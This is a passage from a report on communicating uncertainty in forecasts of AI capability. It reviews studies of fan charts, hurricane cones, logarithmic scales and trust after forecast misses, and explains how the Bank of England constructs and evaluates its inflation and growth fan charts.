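People also often mistake a wider hurricane cone for a bigger storm, according to Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*. The study tested a new version of the graphic that adds inland warnings and found that it may not correct this error. Readers of an AI fan chart might similarly take a wider band to mean a bigger leap in capability, when it means only that the forecaster is less sure.

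One remedy is to draw a wider band. In 2026 the Hurricane Center began testing a cone that covers 90% of storm positions, according to Henson. Fewer storms will leave this cone, but it still has an edge. A much wider cone would alert many people who then see no storm. An issuer of AI forecasts with 90% bands can easily add a sentence saying that about 10% of outcomes are expected to fall outside them.

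### Centre lines, first impressions and familiar charts

A line through the middle of a band also affects where people look. When Mulder and colleagues included a median line, the students' eyes stayed close to it, even when the question was about the maximum. The line sped up their best guesses but slowed their estimates of the extremes. The researchers recommend leaving it out where extremes matter most, as with flood levels. By that reasoning, a forecast of AI capability could keep its central line, while a chart of possible damage from AI might be better without one.

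The first forecast people see can affect their decisions more when further forecasts cost money. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 people to act as an electricity grid operator and decide whether to switch off a power line before high winds could blow it down and start a fire. Each person began with one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more. When extra forecasts were free, people looked at five or six in total, and the order made no difference. When each extra forecast cost one cent, many people decided after seeing only the first, and they made worse decisions if that forecast was extreme. A reader who sees only a headline about the top of an AI forecast's range is in a similar position.

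People also infer probabilities that a chart doesn't show. Tak, Toet and Van Erp (2015), in *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, asked people how likely the temperature was to exceed various values. Their answers implied something close to a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve in which outcomes near the middle are the most likely. This is encouraging because it means people don't treat every value inside a band as equally likely. But the chart's style changed the probabilities they gave to values outside the band, so the design of the edge matters here too.

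Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. In an experiment with US influenza forecasts, 301 people each used one of four displays to advise imaginary friends, for example on whether to travel. Average comprehension was about 6.0 out of 8 with bar charts and 4.6 with 90% intervals, yet people were about equally confident with every display. Those who said they knew their display well were more confident but scored lower, perhaps because they were less careful. The eye-tracking results fit this explanation, since students spent 17% of their time on the fan chart's key and 8% on the box plot's, and the fan chart was probably new to most of them.

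An issuer should therefore test a chart by asking people questions with right answers. If it only asks them whether the chart is clear, it may choose the version they misread most confidently.

### Plain words alongside the chart

Good writing can help readers as much as good design. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, worked with the Bank of England to test four versions of the Bank's quarterly Inflation Report online. The most successful was a "Relatable Summary", which explained the Bank's decision more clearly and related the numbers to daily life, such as by showing what 2% inflation would mean for the cost of a basket of goods next year.

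This version raised comprehension scores by over 40% compared with the Bank's traditional summary, and by 13% compared with its existing Visual Summary. People also rated it as more trustworthy than the traditional text. The test covered the Bank's message as a whole, so it does not show that plain words help people read error bands. But it suggests that most people would find AI forecasts easier to follow if they described familiar work, such as "a task that takes an engineer a week" instead of "a 40-hour time horizon".

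### Reading a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples instead of the equal amounts they represent on a linear scale. The step from 1 hour to 10 hours is therefore as tall as the step from 10 hours to 100, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

Charts of AI time horizons need a logarithmic scale because the values differ so much. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about 48-fold in two years. On a linear chart tall enough for the newest model, a model from two years earlier would sit at about 2% of the height, and older ones would be indistinguishable from zero.

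Many people misread logarithmic charts, which newspapers used for COVID-19 data. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of US COVID-19 deaths, half on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. They asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group, though both groups were similarly confident. The logarithmic group also predicted deaths a week later less accurately, with an average of 71,250, compared with 63,429 in the linear group and an actual figure of 54,256. Despite predicting more deaths, the logarithmic group said they were less worried.

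Prior knowledge of the pandemic may even have helped the logarithmic group. The full paper, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), includes a similar question about an invented infection. Its regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. The logarithmic group did far worse than guessing, so the scale must have misled people.

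However, the questions about past deaths suited a linear scale because they were about absolute increases. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) tested both reading and prediction with 95 students in Lithuania, using invented case numbers for three countries. On the logarithmic chart, the answer to one question was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. That point is about 300, but many students read it as 500. Only 42% of those using the logarithmic chart were right, compared with 86% of those using a linear one.

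The result reversed when students were asked which of two other countries a growing outbreak would resemble: 96% chose correctly with the logarithmic scale, compared with 60% with the linear scale. When asked to predict an exact number, students with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, also found advantages to the logarithmic scale. They briefed 122 volunteers on how it works, showed them the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated growth most on linear charts with a tall axis, where the early rise looks flat. On logarithmic charts, their estimates were close to correct for growth of about 31% a day, and the height of the axis made no difference. At faster rates, people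 underestimated growth on both scales.

A short explanation seems to help. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides about the scale and then repeated the questions. Correct readings of the halfway point rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students, which was not a significant change. The second set of charts also had more labels and gridlines, and no comparison group repeated the questions without the explanation, so the explanation may account for only part of the improvement.

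Misreading a chart does not always change what people want done. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found that whether a chart used a logarithmic or linear scale made no difference to 2,500 Canadians' support for staying at home. A third group, which saw no chart, gave similar answers. Most people had probably made up their minds about the pandemic by April 2020. Opinions about AI may be less settled, so a misleading chart could do more harm.

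### What carries over to AI time horizons

None of these experiments put an error band on a logarithmic scale, which could cause further mistakes. The invented forecast of a 60-hour horizon has a 90% band from 30 to 120 hours. On a logarithmic chart the two edges are equally far from the centre, because one is half of 60 and the other is double. In hours, the upper part of the band is twice as large as the lower part. Readers who picture a symmetrical bell curve, as those in the temperature study did, could conclude that the horizon is as likely to exceed the forecast by at least 30 hours as to fall short by at least 30, when the first is much more likely.

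Such a forecast also involves two percentages that are easy to confuse. The 50% in the time horizon is the AI system's success rate, while the 90% is the chance that the band contains the horizon. Someone who confuses them might think the system will succeed on 90% of tasks between 30 and 120 hours long. The inflation charts didn't have this problem, so the share of people who can read a probability from an AI fan chart may be lower than the 50% found for inflation.

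The evidence still favours a logarithmic fan chart for showing whether a trend is continuing, provided that readers don't have to work out amounts from it. The issuer could label the axis at familiar lengths of time, such as an hour, a working day, a week and a month, and print the main values on the chart. It could also put the forecast into words: "In six months, we expect the best public model to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person 60 hours. The task length could easily be 30 hours or 120, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it will fall outside that range."

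An issuer could cheaply test whether people understand this. McMahon and colleagues paid each participant £3 plus a bonus of up to £2.10. At those rates, paying 300 members of the public would cost at most £1,530.

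## Experiments on trust after a forecast misses

Anyone who publishes regular forecasts will sometimes be badly wrong. An error band might protect the issuer by warning people in advance that the outcome could differ from the forecast. It might also weaken the forecast from the start by drawing attention to how much the issuer doesn't know. Economists have tested both ideas with inflation forecasts. In the most relevant experiment, forecasts with bands had slightly less influence at first but kept more of it after the worst misses. The bands in that experiment were accurate, but a new issuer of AI forecasts could not be sure that its own were.

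### Before and after a miss

McMahon and colleagues, whose first experiment found that half of the public could read a probability from a fan chart, ran a second one on how people react when a forecast goes wrong. Participants from the UK public predicted inflation in an invented economy in four stages:

- **Prior.** They saw 12 years of past inflation, with the central bank's forecast for each year, and predicted inflation for the next three years.
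- **Forecast.** They saw the central bank's own forecast for those years and could change their predictions. Some saw a point forecast, some a fan chart with a 70% band and some a fan chart with a 90% band.
- **Miss.** They learned what inflation had been in the first of the three years. It differed from the forecast by an amount and in a direction that the researchers chose at random. Participants could then revise their predictions for the other two years.
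- **Revised forecast.** The central bank issued a new forecast in the same format, and participants made their final predictions.

People earned more money for more accurate predictions. The researchers generated the inflation figures from an economic model and gave the central bank the best forecast the model allowed. They measured anchoring, meaning how close people's own predictions stayed to that forecast. The table shows the results for the last of the three years.

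| Stage | Within 0.5 percentage points of the best forecast | Within 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 65% | 36% |
| Forecast | 90% | 70% |
| Miss | 65% | 41% |
| Revised forecast | 84% | 58% |

On the looser measure, the miss erased the forecast's entire gain. Some movement was reasonable, because people had just learned something new about inflation and had not yet heard the central bank's assessment of it, so the drop does not prove that they lost confidence in the bank. The gap between 90% and 84% is better evidence of damage, because people had a new forecast both times. On the stricter measure, the gap is twice as large, at 12 percentage points.

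The experiment had about 800 participants, not the 1,600 reported in the paper's abstract. Each went through the four stages twice, in two different economies, once with a point forecast and once with a fan chart. This produced 1,598 observations, 799 of them from the first run.

### How much the fan chart helped

The value of the fan chart depended on the kind of miss. McMahon and colleagues call a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the level the central bank expected in the third year. Suppose the bank forecasts 3% for this year and 2% for the third. An outcome of 4% this year would be unlucky, while 2.5% would be lucky because it is closer to 2% than the bank forecast.

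The next table compares people who saw fan charts with people who saw point forecasts. It gives the difference in their average distance from the best forecast, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The right-hand column uses only the first run, before anyone had seen both formats.

| Stage | Fan chart's effect, both runs | Fan chart's effect, first run only |
|---|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 3 further away | 5 further away |
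| After any miss | 1 closer (not significant) | 2 further away (not significant) |
| After an unlucky miss | 5 closer | No difference |
| After a large unlucky miss | 12 closer | 6 closer (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | 25 closer | 15 closer |
| After the revised forecast | 1 further away (not significant) | 4 further away (weakly significant) |

In the combined data from both runs, people who had seen a fan chart stayed 25 basis points closer to the best forecast after the worst misses. This is a large effect, since such misses added about 29 basis points to the drift of people who had seen a point forecast. In the first run alone, the benefit was 15 basis points, against an extra drift of 39. McMahon and colleagues had worried that people who saw a fan chart first would treat the later point forecast more cautiously, but this would shrink the combined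 benefit, so it cannot explain why that benefit is larger. An analysis of both runs that does not compare each person with themselves also gives about 15 basis points, which is the safer figure to rely on.

McMahon and colleagues aptly compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, since the issuer accepts a small loss on every forecast in return for a benefit only after a bad miss. They argue that the benefit probably outweighs the loss even if bad misses are only occasional. Their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, the fan chart made no significant difference. By a crude calculation using only the 3-point loss and the 25-point benefit, the worst kind of miss would have to follow at least one forecast in eight for the benefit to make up for the loss. With the first-run figures, it would have to follow one in three.

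An issuer could still want to state its uncertainty if losing people's trust after a bad miss does more harm than having slightly less influence beforehand. This seems likely for AI, because if a safety institute predicted slow progress and a new model then far exceeded the forecast, governments would need the institute's next forecast more than usual.

The protection also seems to be temporary. Once people had seen the revised forecast, those with fan charts were no better anchored than those with point forecasts, although the paper's conclusion describes the benefit as persisting. But the experiment showed everyone the revised forecast and paid them to use it. Outside the laboratory, as McMahon and colleagues point out, people who feel misled may never look at the next edition. If so, even a temporary benefit could matter a great deal.

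### What the width of the band changed

McMahon and colleagues found no significant difference between the 70% and 90% bands in how well they protected the forecast. They infer that admitting uncertainty matters more than measuring it precisely. That would help AI forecasters, who have little data for measuring uncertainty, but the detailed results are mixed. After large unlucky misses, both bands cut the drift by about 12 basis points. Across all unlucky misses, the 90% band cut it by 11 basis points and the 70% band did not cut it.

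Width clearly affected how much uncertainty people expected. The instructions asked participants to give a range with each prediction, with bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value". Most ranges were far too narrow, with between 65% and 75% of them narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which contains only the middle half of past values. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a range that covers 90% of them is about 2.4 times as wide as the interquartile range.

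The 90% band widened people's ranges by about 10% of the interquartile range, and by 14% after the worst misses. The 70% band had almost no effect at first. People therefore learned something from the 90% band, but their ranges were still much too narrow on average.

The payment rule may have made people look more overconfident than they were, because it paid more for narrow ranges as long as they contained the outcome. *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2024) used a rule of this type, with a reward inversely proportional to the range's width. Halving the range doubles the reward but cuts the chance of winning it by less than half, since outcomes near the middle are the most likely. Someone who cared only about their average earnings would therefore choose a very narrow range. Everyone faced the same incentive, so it cannot explain why the wide band led to wider ranges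 than the point forecast did.

### Why other studies favour point forecasts

Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about bands. In their laboratory economy, groups of seven people predicted inflation one and two periods ahead, and the median of their predictions helped determine actual inflation. A computerised central bank gave some groups no forecast, some a point forecast, and some the same forecast with a band of one standard deviation on either side.

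Rholes and Petersen counted a prediction as using the central bank's forecast if it was within 5 basis points of that forecast. For the next period, 41% of predictions met this test when people saw a point forecast and 34% when they saw a band. For the period after that, the figures were 31% and 23%. The band also raised the error people expected in their own predictions by about 14 basis points.

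Rholes and Petersen treat this extra doubt as a cost, while McMahon and colleagues treat wider ranges as a sign of learning. Both views make sense for a central bank, which wants the public to understand the risks but also to expect inflation near its target, because those expectations help to keep inflation there. A safety institute has no target for AI capability that it needs people to believe in. It should therefore worry less about expectations becoming slightly less anchored and more about whether people have a realistic idea of what could happen.

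McMahon and colleagues suggest that point forecasts have an advantage in one-shot settings, where people see a forecast but not yet the outcome. Rholes and Petersen's experiment fits this explanation poorly. Their participants made predictions over two sequences of 30 periods and saw each period's outcome as they went. They had many chances to see the central bank's forecasts miss, but they still relied more on forecasts without an uncertainty band than on those with one.

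One possible reason is coordination. When a group's predictions affect inflation, each person does better by copying the central bank's number if the others are going to copy it, and a single number is easier to agree on than a range. But Rholes and Petersen also gave some people an economy of their own, where they had nobody to coordinate with, and the point forecast still led by 38% to 25%.

The size of the misses is a better explanation. Rholes and Petersen's economy had ordinary random shocks, and their results are averages over all periods. McMahon and colleagues created large misses and analyzed them separately. When they averaged over every miss, they found no significant benefit from bands either. The two experiments are compatible if bands help only after severe misses and slightly weaken a forecast the rest of the time.

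*The Effects of Communicating Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations* (Kostyshyna and Petersen, 2023) complicates this with a survey of 5,000 Canadian households in April and May 2020. On average, the households expected inflation of 7% to 8%, when it was about 1.9%. The researchers told some of them that the Bank of Canada expected 2%, and told others the same thing with a 95% confidence interval. To the researchers' surprise, including the interval brought people's expectations closer to the forecast in the short run. McMahon and colleagues nevertheless cite this survey as evidence that point forecasts anchor expectations better at first.

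The households' earlier beliefs may explain the difference. Most participants in the UK experiment already expected something close to the best forecast before they saw it. The Canadian households were several percentage points away, and a range would have shown them that 7% was implausible. Kostyshyna and Petersen found that ranges were especially effective for people whose earlier beliefs lay outside them. Most readers of an AI forecast would probably be more like these households, since few people know even roughly what the current time horizon is.

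The advantage did not last. Six months later, the precise forecast still affected expectations, but the effect of ranges depended on education. Among the least educated, people who had received ranges expected inflation to be about one percentage point higher than people who had received precise figures did. Among more educated people, ranges lowered expectations by about 1.2 points. Kostyshyna and Petersen report in a later paper, *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, that communicating uncertainty did not change the level of expectations, so the short-run advantage may not be robust.

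The survey also ended too early to show how people react when a forecast misses. Canadian inflation a year later was 3.5%, well above the 2% forecast, but the researchers had asked their last questions after about six months.

### Recent misses do the most damage

People judge a regular forecaster by its past record as well as its latest miss. McMahon and Rholes tested how people weigh that record. They showed people in the United States three years of a central bank's quarterly inflation forecasts beside actual inflation, asked them to predict inflation, then revealed the bank's next forecast and let them revise their prediction. The weight a person gave the bank's forecast is the share of the gap between it and their first prediction that they closed. Someone who first predicts 4%, sees a forecast of 2% and moves to 3% gives it a weight of 50%.

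About 500 people each saw three records with the same average error, 0.83 percentage points, but with the large errors at different times.

| Record | Average error in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Weight given to the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large misses early | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 64% |
| Steady misses | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 59% |
| Large misses recently | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.71 | 11% |

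The bank lost most of its influence when its final year was bad. If people had judged it by its average error over the three years, the weights would have been about the same. McMahon and Rholes estimate that people based about 98% of their judgement on the last four quarters when the final year was bad, and about 68% when it was good. The pattern was similar when the bank's forecasts were too high instead of too low, and when people predicted average inflation over three years.

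People were surprisingly tolerant of a forecaster who was always bad. A bank that missed by an average of 1.71 points in all three years got a weight of 47%, several times that of the bank with an equally bad final year but a better earlier record. People may have concluded that something had gone wrong with the second bank's methods. McMahon and Rholes doubt that this fully explains the result, but the same conclusion would often be sensible for AI forecasts, because a forecaster who extended a trend successfully for two years and then missed badly might be using a trend that no longer holds.

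Financial markets showed a similar pattern. McMahon and Rholes examined UK government bond yields around 72 of the Bank of England's inflation reports between 1997 and 2015. Yields reacted more strongly to a report when the Bank's forecasts had been better than average for the previous three quarters. One good quarter made no significant difference, which suggests an issuer has to forecast well for some time before its forecasts gain influence.

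An issuer can regain some trust by adding a written statement to its forecast. In another version of the experiment, the bank with the bad final year did this, and people gave its forecast more weight when the statement simply supported it. Reporting that the bank had done better than other forecasters increased the weight further, while reporting that it had done worse cancelled the gain. It made no difference whether the bank blamed its misses on outside shocks or on its own policy errors. If people react to AI forecasts in the same way, a company whose forecast misses has little to gain from blaming outside events for its own errors.

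McMahon and Rholes used only point forecasts, and McMahon and colleagues showed people only one miss in each economy. Neither study therefore tested whether an error band would preserve trust in a forecaster through a whole year of bad misses, when the forecaster would need it most.

### Anchoring and trust

These experiments measure whether people use a forecast, which is only part of trusting its issuer. A participant can copy the central bank's number because doing so benefits them, without believing that the bank is honest or competent. Even participants who trust the bank completely may move away from an old forecast after learning that inflation has changed. McMahon and colleagues connect their results to van der Bles and others (2020), which they read as suggesting that openness about uncertainty can promote trust in institutions. Their own data are about inflation predictions, so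 they cannot directly confirm this.

The stakes were also low. A wrong prediction cost participants part of a bonus, and the invented central bank had never affected their wages or mortgages. People who lose their jobs after an AI company forecasts slow progress might be much less forgiving. They would also have reasons to suspect the company's motives, while participants had no reason to suspect those of a computerised central bank.

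### If the bands are too narrow

The most important caveat to the UK results is that the fan charts were guaranteed to be correct. McMahon and colleagues calculated the bands from the same model that generated inflation, so a 90% band contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. Real forecasters do not know the true model, so they have to estimate their bands from past errors or judgement, and may get them wrong.

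Suppose an institute's 90% bands are half as wide as they should be. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 41% of outcomes will fall outside the bands instead of 10%. If the errors are also independent, the chance of two misses in a row rises from 1% to about 17%. Because people weigh recent performance heavily, the institute could lose most of its influence after a run like this.

Such misses might do more harm than misses by a point forecast. An issuer can fairly say it warned people about an outcome that falls inside its band, but if outcomes keep falling outside, it has been wrong about the future and also about how much it knew. Alternatively, any admission of uncertainty may reduce the loss of trust, as McMahon and colleagues' interpretation of their width results implies. Their comparison cannot settle this, because their narrower band was accurately labelled 70%, which is very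 different from a band labelled 90% that contains only 59% of outcomes.

Rholes and Petersen's experiment comes closer to testing bands that could be wrong. Its central bank calculated forecasts and bands assuming that participants would form rational expectations, but many did not. Some participants who each had an economy to themselves ignored the forecast at first, which made inflation depart from it. Rholes and Petersen think this is probably why these participants then lost faith in the forecasts. But they did not vary the accuracy of the bands separately, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much harm a misleading band does by itself.

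Researchers could run a simple, direct test by repeating the UK experiment over ten or more rounds with three groups. Two equal groups would see bands labelled 90%, but the bands would contain 90% of outcomes for one group and 60% for the other. The third group would see only point forecasts. If people with the misleading bands ended up less anchored to the forecasts than people with point forecasts, an issuer that could not estimate its errors would do better to wait before publishing bands, or to make them deliberately wide.

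An issuer can help readers correct for bands that are too narrow by publishing its record beside each new forecast. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich gave 1,036 US residents a real professional forecast of inflation and told them how many of the forecaster's last ten annual forecasts had missed by more than one percentage point. When the record was worse, people moved their own expectations less towards the forecast and were rightly less certain afterwards. They also moved less when the same information was presented in a more complicated form, so an issuer should state its record as plainly as possible, for example "four of our last ten outcomes fell outside the 90% band".

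## How the Bank of England builds a fan chart and how accurate the bands were

Error bands help an issuer only if they are about the right width. The Bank of England has published fan charts since 1996, long enough for economists to check them against outcomes. Its early inflation bands were too wide. Its inflation bands from 2004 to 2025 were fairly well calibrated, even with the large forecast errors of 2021 to 2023. Its bands for economic growth have been less reliable.

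### From one shaded band to a fan

The UK adopted an inflation target in 1992. Interest rates affect prices only after a delay, so the Bank of England had to act on where inflation was heading. In February 1993 it launched an Inflation Report with a two-year forecast, drawn as a central line inside a single shaded band. The band extended on each side of the line by the average size of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, so inflation should have fallen inside it just over half the time.

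*The Inflation Report projections*, by Britton, Fisher and Whitley of the Bank, explains why the Bank gave up this chart. Readers concentrated on the central line and gave too much weight to small changes in it. Many mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits. The chart also could not show that inflation was more likely to be above the line than below it. To address these problems, the Bank introduced a fan chart for inflation in February 1996, and it added one for growth in November 1997.

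### Centre, width and skew

The Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set UK interest rates, is responsible for the forecast. Bank staff prepare drafts over about six weeks, and the committee discusses and changes them.

The committee starts with the path it considers most likely. It chooses the main assumptions, staff run them through economic models, and both groups use their judgement to adjust the results. Statisticians call the most likely value the mode.

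The Bank bases the fan's width on its past forecast errors, which have usually been larger for forecasts that look further ahead, so the fan widens. In the 1990s staff used the errors of the previous ten years. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, reports that they had since moved to errors from 2004 onwards, with less weight on those of 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee can choose a different width from the one these errors imply. It temporarily widened the fans in February 2003 because of the threat of war in Iraq, according to the Bank's 2005 article *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*. Bernanke found that such changes were rare.

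The committee more often adjusts the skew, which allows for unequal risks above and below the forecast. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks, and their customers received windfall payments. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to be higher than expected than lower.

To quantify such a worry, staff rerun the forecast with the alternative assumption and multiply the change in inflation by the probability the committee gives that assumption. For example, if heavier spending would add 0.8 percentage points to inflation and has a 25% chance, it raises the average forecast by 0.2 points. The sum of all these effects is the gap between the average forecast and the most likely one, which the Bank uses as its measure of skew.

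### The two-piece normal distribution

The centre, width and skew together fix a probability distribution for each future date. The Bank uses the two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to a book by Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, that appeared in 1897. Its density is

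f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ1²) for x below μ

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ2²) for x above μ

Here μ is the mode, σ1 is the spread below it and σ2 the spread above it. The constant A = 2 / (√(2π) × (σ1 + σ2)) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the two spreads are equal, the result is an ordinary bell curve. If they differ, then

probability of an outcome below μ = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2)

mean = μ + √(2/π) × (σ2 − σ1)

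Suppose the committee thinks inflation of 2% is most likely, with a spread of 1 percentage point below and 1.5 percentage points above. The probability that inflation falls below 2% is 1/2.5, or 40%. The mean is 2 + 0.80 × 0.5, or about 2.4%. Inflation has a 30% chance of exceeding 3% and a 13% chance of falling below 1%.

A reader who saw only the central 2% would miss most of this. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, criticised the Bank for featuring the mode, because the mode understates average inflation when the risks are mostly upward. The mode is the best single forecast only for someone who considers all errors equally bad, whatever their size.

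An AI issuer would also have to state whether its central figure is the mode or the median, because the chart would look the same either way. In the invented forecast of a 60-hour time horizon, with a band from 30 to 120, the horizon has a two-thirds chance of exceeding 60 hours if 60 is the mode of a two-piece normal, but only a one-half chance if 60 is the median.

### The white space outside the fan

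To shade the original fan, the Bank started at the mode and moved outwards in both directions, keeping the two edges equally likely, until it had enclosed 10% of the probability. It gave that strip the darkest colour, then added paler pairs of strips, each pair containing another 10%, until the fan covered 90%. In the example above, the full fan would run from about 0.4% to 4.5%.

The Bank left the last 10% of the probability white. In the example, 4% lies below the fan and 6% above. Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, point out that the published chart shows how often outcomes should fall outside the fan but not how far outside, so it doesn't distinguish inflation of 5% from inflation of 15% when both are outside. Most economists who graded the fans assumed that the two-piece normal continued into the white space, which gives the Bank a more exact view of extreme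 events than the chart shows.

Central banks differ in how much probability their forecast bands cover. Mitchell and Weale report bands meant to contain the outcome about 70% of the time for the staff of the US Federal Reserve and for Australia's central bank, and 57.5% of the time for the European Central Bank. Outcomes should therefore fall outside the European Central Bank's band more than four times in ten.

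### How to grade a band

The simplest way to check the bands is to count how many outcomes fell inside them. The Bank's 2005 article did this for two central bands, one meant to contain 30% of outcomes and the other 50%.

| Forecast | Number of outcomes | In central 30% band | In central 50% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
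| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

The 82% is 18 outcomes out of 22. If the forecasts were independent and the bands correct, a count that high would have about a 0.2% chance. But the Bank issues a new two-year forecast every quarter, so one surprise can affect eight or nine forecasts in a row, and even the best possible forecaster would have long runs of misses in the same direction. The 22 forecasts cover only about three non-overlapping two-year periods. The count suggests that the bands were too wide but is far from proof.

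A count also doesn't show where in the band each outcome fell. The probability integral transform gives this as the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. In May 2002, for instance, the Bank's forecast for inflation a year later was centred on 2.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Inflation turned out to be 2.90%, at the 95th percentile.

If the forecast probabilities are right, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many forecasts. If they bunch in the middle, the bands were too wide, and if they pile up at both ends, the bands were too narrow. If most are above 50, the forecasts were too low.

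A forecaster can pass this test and still be of little use. Suppose inflation exceeds its target in half of all quarters. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which quarters will be above target. One who says 90% before half of the quarters and 10% before the rest, and is right nine times out of ten, is equally well calibrated and far more useful.

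The Brier score separates the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. Galbraith and van Norden (2009), in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, use the fact that the score splits into parts:

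Brier score = variance of the results + calibration error − resolution

Resolution measures how well the forecaster tells likely cases from unlikely ones. Here the variance is 0.25 and neither forecaster has any calibration error, so the whole difference of 0.16 comes from resolution.

To score a complete distribution, economists often use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. Suppose two inflation forecasts are bell curves centred on 2%, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the other of 1 point. If inflation is 2.2%, the narrow forecast scores −0.3 and the wide one −0.9. If inflation is 4%, the scores are −8.2 and −2.9. A forecaster therefore gains a little from narrow bands when they are right and loses heavily when they are wrong, which discourages both very wide and very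 narrow bands.

### What the evaluations found

Early studies found that the Bank had overstated the uncertainty in its inflation forecasts. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) evaluated 22 one-year-ahead forecasts that the Bank made between 1997 and 2002. Fifteen outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where 11 would be expected, and at most one fell outside the 90% band, where about two would be expected. The average error was only 0.01 percentage points, so the forecasts were well centred. But the errors had a standard deviation of 0.42 points, while the fan charts implied 0.59 on average, about 40% too much.

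Clements (2004), in *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation*, also checked the probabilities of inflation falling in the ranges that mattered most to the committee. According to Galbraith and van Norden, Wallis and Clements found that in this period forecasts for the current and next quarter fitted well, but year-ahead forecasts overstated the chance of high inflation.

The growth fans had the opposite fault at short horizons. In the 2005 article, 12 out of about 30 outcomes for the current quarter were above the 98th percentile, when fewer than one would be expected. The main cause was that statisticians kept revising past growth upwards, so the Bank was often wrong about a quarter that had already begun. It widened the near-term growth fans in August 2005.

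By then the Bank had almost halved the width of its inflation fan since 1998, and several outside economists thought it should be narrower still. The Bank's economists disagreed because they couldn't fully explain why the economy had become so stable, and so didn't want to assume it would stay that way. The financial crisis soon supported their caution, as the fans from early 2008 had given little probability to the inflation and growth that followed. An evaluation in 2005 could not have measured the benefit of allowing for such a crisis, because it had not yet happened.

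The growth forecasts had problems with resolution as well as calibration. Galbraith and van Norden tested resolution by checking whether the Bank's forecasts could distinguish quarters in which inflation would exceed its target from quarters in which it would not, and did the same for growth above 2.5%. The inflation forecasts had useful resolution up to about a year ahead, but the growth forecasts had almost none beyond one quarter. A growth fan for next year could therefore have the right width and still predict growth above 2.5% little better than its past frequency would.

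The most recent comparison, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), compares the fans with quantile regressions, statistical models that estimate each percentile of the future outcome directly from current data such as oil prices and financial conditions. The models forecast each date from 2004 to early 2025 using only earlier data. The inflation fans passed the paper's joint tests of calibration across all horizons. The growth fans passed only the version that gave most weight to the near future.

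Aikman and colleagues conclude that the regressions do better than the Bank's fans in some respects, especially in the tails (the extreme outcomes at either end). This holds mainly for growth forecasts a year or more ahead. For inflation, the Bank's fans were more accurate in both the tails and the centre at every horizon except three years. The regressions also failed all the joint calibration tests for growth, so they aren't a ready replacement.

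Mitchell and Weale found a simpler method that beat the committee's own growth fans. They fitted a curve to the middle of the Bank's past errors and left the size of extreme errors unspecified, so a financial crisis or a pandemic could not distort the rest of the fan. They also judged that the Federal Reserve's staff could get satisfactory bands for growth from an ordinary bell curve and the last 20 years of errors. Their findings and the comparison by Aikman and colleagues suggest that the committee's judgement has helped more with inflation, which it partly controls, than with growth.

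### When an assumption turns out wrong

The Bank's forecast is conditional on several assumptions, though all of these grades treat it as a simple prediction. The Bank assumes that interest rates and energy prices will follow the paths implied by financial markets, that the government will do what it has announced, and that the exchange rate will follow a set formula. Bernanke stresses that the committee need not believe any of these assumptions. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) calls such forecasts "what-if" exercises.

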